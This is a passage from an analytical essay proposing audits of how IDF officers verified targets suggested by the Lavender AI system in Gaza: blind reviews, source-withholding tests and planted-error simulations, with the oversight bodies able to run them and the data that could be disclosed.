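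The sample does not need to be large. If the team traced 300 files and found a separate origin for every one, very probably fewer than 1 percent of all files would lack one (when a sample contains no failures, statisticians use 3 divided by the sample size, here 3 ÷ 300, as a rough upper limit on the failure rate). At four hours per file, the tracing would take ten people three working weeks.

The main weakness is that files change. Staff may have added a captured document months later, and after April 2024 they had a motive to tidy up old files. The team would need backups from 2023, or at least the times the server recorded rather than dates people typed in. Information from a separate source can also be wrong, for example if an informant has a grudge.

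### Reviewing old files without the score

In a blind review, analysts judge old files without knowing what Lavender or the first officer concluded. The team would take 600 files of people approved as targets and mix in files of people Lavender had not marked, so that reviewers could not assume the answer was always yes. It would remove the score, the original decision and everything added after the approval. Analysts who had no part in the original decisions would then judge, with no time limit, whether the evidence showed that the man belonged to the military wing and whether he was the person using the phone. They could also answer that they could not tell.

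The measure is the share of people the officers approved whom the reviewers would not have approved. If it came to a few percent, the IDF could fairly say that its officers had reached the conclusions a careful analyst would. If it came to 30 percent, the officers had either hardly looked at the cases or applied a much looser criterion than the reviewers did.

The team could also test whether the score influences reviewers by showing it to the reviewers of 300 of the approved files, chosen at random, and hiding it from the reviewers of the other 300. Suppose they approved 92 percent of the files when they saw the score and 74 percent when they did not. That difference of 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six either way, would show that seeing the score made reviewers more likely to approve a file. It would be direct evidence of automation bias among today's analysts, but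 only indirect evidence about analysts in 2023.

Nobody has a reliable list of who was a militant, so the reviewers' answer is another opinion, and they may repeat a mistake in the old records. The reviewers could partly address this by comparing the approved names with the armed groups' own documents, which the army reportedly acquired. But a man missing from those documents may still have been a fighter whom nobody recorded.

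### Withholding one kind of source

For this test, the team would restore a copy of Lavender's data and software as they were on a particular day in autumn 2023. It would remove one kind of source, run the software again and give analysts the files without that source. A name passes the test if the remaining evidence would still justify approving it. The team would then put that source back and repeat the test with another kind removed.

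The table gives invented results for two armies, each starting with 1,000 approved names.

| What the team withholds | Names that survive in Army A | Names that survive in Army B |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial and satellite images | 980 | 900 |
| Human sources | 970 | 850 |
| Captured documents | 940 | 820 |
| Everything derived from phones | 120 | 700 |

In Army A, 88 percent of the cases lack enough evidence without phone data. Informants and images add entries to the files but can rarely support a case alone. Army B would lose some names whichever source the team removed, but most of its names have support from several sources. Results like Army B's would favour the IDF's account of analysts who draw on many sources, while results like Army A's would favour the reporters' sources, who describe heavy reliance on phones.

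A collapse shows dependence on one source but not error, since Army A may have had excellent phone intelligence. The test also discounts one useful check, because an officer who listens to a call and notices a different voice is relying on phone data too. It is technically difficult as well, because "everything derived from phones" includes addresses and labels that staff inferred from phones years ago. If the team misses some of these, too many names will survive. The team would also need the exact version of the software, which may no longer exist if staff updated Lavender as often as Colonel Yoav's unit updated its systems in May 2021.

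### Planting mistakes in a simulation

Airport security software sometimes adds an image of a gun to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, so that managers can see how many guns their staff miss. A military could test its analysts in the same way by adding false names to the targets they check, but only on a copy of the system with no connection to the real one, because a false name in the live system could get somebody killed.

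The team would write 200 files about invented people who are not militants. In 50 of them, a fighter's phone has passed to his wife, and in another 50, to his brother. Another 50 describe men who share a fighter's name, and the last 50 describe civil defence workers whose records are all correct. The team would add 200 files about invented militants, because otherwise an analyst who rejected every file would get a perfect score. Analysts would review the files under the instructions and at the pace of late October 2023, then again under the full standard operating procedure.

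The test would measure the share of false files that analysts catch, for each type of mistake, and the share of militants they wrongly reject. An officer who checks only the target's sex can catch at most the 50 wives, or 25 percent of the false files. If analysts working as they did in 2023 caught 80 percent, including most of the brothers, the short checks would be much better than critics believe. If they caught the wives and almost nobody else, the result would support B.'s description of what his check could do.

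This is the only test in which the team knows every right answer, because it invents the files. But the test is less realistic. Analysts who know they are taking part in an exercise will probably be more careful than B. was in the second month of a war, and invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. The team would also need to know what the 2023 instructions were, so somebody would have to produce them first.

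### Who could obtain the material

The military's own investigators have the best access and could easily obtain the logs. The General Staff's Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism (FFAM) examines exceptional incidents and passes its findings to military prosecutors. According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, a major general heads it, its staff include specialists in intelligence and targeting, and soldiers have to cooperate with it. The IDF's *Summary of the Examination Into the Incident Involving Rescue Teams and Vehicles* (2025) describes how it collected data from operational systems, orders, surveillance footage and radio recordings when it examined the killing of rescue workers in March 2025.

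The FFAM has also shown that it can reconstruct how soldiers came to misidentify someone. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) includes its findings on the World Central Kitchen strike of April 2024. Troops saw a gunman on an aid truck, concluded that Hamas had taken over the convoy, and later mistook other people for armed men. IDF personnel tried to reach the charity for about half an hour, while they followed the vehicles, to find out who was inside, but nobody got through before the troops fired. An answer would have been an independent check, since the charity's staff did not depend on what the troops had seen.

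By August 19, 2026, the FFAM had completed about 150 reviews and sent them to the prosecutors. The IDF announced decisions on five. None of the five accounts mentions Gospel or Lavender or concerns the bombing of a suspected junior militant's home, though some of the other reviews may. The New Indian Express' *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* reports that the announcement also left out several well-known cases that Israel had promised to investigate, including the strikes on a hospital that killed five journalists in August 2025.

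Prosecutors opened criminal investigations in two of the five cases. Owen (2026), in *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended*, calls such investigations a smokescreen and counts only two soldiers convicted of harming Palestinians since October 7. Just Security, which considers the system's design sound but leaves open whether it works in practice, also counts two convictions, one for theft and one for mistreating detainees, neither involving a strike. But convictions are poor evidence of whether target checks worked, because an officer who followed an instruction to check only a man's sex may have committed no crime. In the World Central Kitchen case, prosecutors found "serious failures" in the identification but no reasonable suspicion of a crime. The FFAM's other task, drawing lessons for the army, is more relevant. However, Israeli law protects the FFAM's material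 from disclosure so that soldiers will speak openly, and the IDF publishes only some of the decisions that follow.

The Military Advocate General (MAG), the IDF's chief lawyer, also has a conflict of interest. He decides whether to open a criminal investigation and has the final say in the army on the law of targeting. Separate branches of his corps do the two jobs, so the lawyers who advised on a strike have no say in how prosecutors handle it. That separation works for a single incident, but if military lawyers approved a general waiver in October 2023, the MAG would be judging his own corps. According to JNS, the chief of staff also told the MAG to examine legal measures against the filmmakers after the first reports on *NAZA*. That instruction is unlikely to encourage witnesses to come to him.

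The State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, is outside the army and has examined other parts of its conduct. i24NEWS's *Le contrôleur de l'État critique la gestion des détenus sécuritaires* reports that the comptroller faulted the IDF for failing to prepare for mass detentions, and the government for adopting AI too slowly. The AI criticism concerned the civil service, not the targeting tools the army already had. In early October 2026 the post was vacant because the High Court had ordered a new vote. A new comptroller could recommend changes but not enforce them, and Ynet's *Warnings ignored* (2026) describes ministries that failed to act on one recommendation after another.

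Israel's High Court has more power. Anyone affected by a military action can petition it, and so can public-interest groups. Just Security notes that during this war the court has required the government to give repeated updates on matters such as food and water for Gaza. It could ask for similar updates on target checks. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, the court called for an independent investigation after such an attack, including of how precisely the army had identified the person. The IDF could reply that the ruling dealt with civilians who take part in hostilities and not with members of an armed group, but such an investigation would have to establish whether the man was a member.

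International courts have less power to obtain this evidence. The International Court of Justice can ask a state for documents but cannot seize them. The International Criminal Court relies on governments to cooperate, and Israel is not a member. Both could more easily hear testimony from former soldiers than obtain server logs.

An outside panel with security clearance would be best placed to carry out the four tests. It could include a retired judge, a statistician and intelligence analysts who had not worked on Gaza. It could resolve the IDF's complaint, in its September statement, that nobody can verify whether the film's witnesses served. A witness could give the panel his name in confidence, and the panel could look up his log entries for the weeks he describes. He would need a guarantee that the panel would not pass his name to the army.

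Only the government could give a panel this kind of access. In 2010 it set up the Turkel Commission, whose recommendations led to the FFAM. More recently it has repeatedly blocked an outside inquiry into the failures of October 7, according to Ynet's *Between accountability and absurdity*. Since it has resisted an inquiry even into an attack on its own citizens, it is unlikely to open one into Lavender voluntarily.

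Israel's response to the World Central Kitchen strike is a partial precedent for disclosure. A special adviser's report published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT, 2024) records that the IDF presented the FFAM's first findings to the charity and to officials from the affected countries three days after the strike. The findings included breaches of the rules of engagement and of standard operating procedures. Israel can therefore tell outsiders quickly whether soldiers followed unpublished rules. But findings contain less evidence than the files behind them. Foreign governments had also pressed for answers because their own citizens were among the dead, and families in Gaza have no government with similar influence.

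### Secrecy and what the IDF could release

The IDF has good reasons to keep most of this material secret. A target file may reveal which phones the IDF can intercept or who its informants are. Militants would learn from a list of Lavender's features which habits to avoid. Even a list of reasons for rejection could be risky, since a unique entry might identify an informant. Older records may still be sensitive because the IDF may still use the same methods of interception.

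None of this rules out publishing totals. The table lists figures for October and November 2023 that would answer much of the dispute.

| What the IDF could publish | What the public would learn | What would stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approvals in which someone opened an original source | Whether analysts looked behind the summary | The sources |
| Rejections in broad groups, such as identity, membership and civilian harm | Whether anyone checked who the target was | Individual cases |
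| Share of sampled files with a separate origin | Whether the evidence was independent | The type of source |
| Dates on which the examination rule changed, with the changed sentence | Whether commanders waived the check | The rest of the SOP |
| Dates on which staff lowered a threshold, and the rejection rate before and after | Whether checks tightened as names got weaker | The threshold and the features |

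The IDF could avoid exposing a lone informant by merging any group with fewer than, say, ten cases into a larger one. It already publishes more sensitive detail when it wants to explain its actions. For example, its account of the shell that hit a Médecins Sans Frontières building in February 2024 describes the troops' route, what they could see from it, and which information had not reached them.

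If the IDF compiled the figures alone, it could choose flattering ones, which is the strongest argument for letting outsiders choose the sample and do the counting. The IDF could also deposit a sealed copy of the logs with a court before anyone agreed on the method, so that nobody could alter them afterwards. This would disclose nothing, and it is the most urgent step because no later inquiry can trace a file whose logs the army has deleted.

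The reporters also have secrets to protect. The Guardian told JTA that it checked the witnesses partly against leaked classified documents. If one of these is an order from October 2023 that changed what officers had to examine, the newspaper could publish its date and paraphrase the relevant sentence. If so few people received the order that even this might expose the source, the Guardian could instead show the document to a panel, which would need to say only whether such an order existed.
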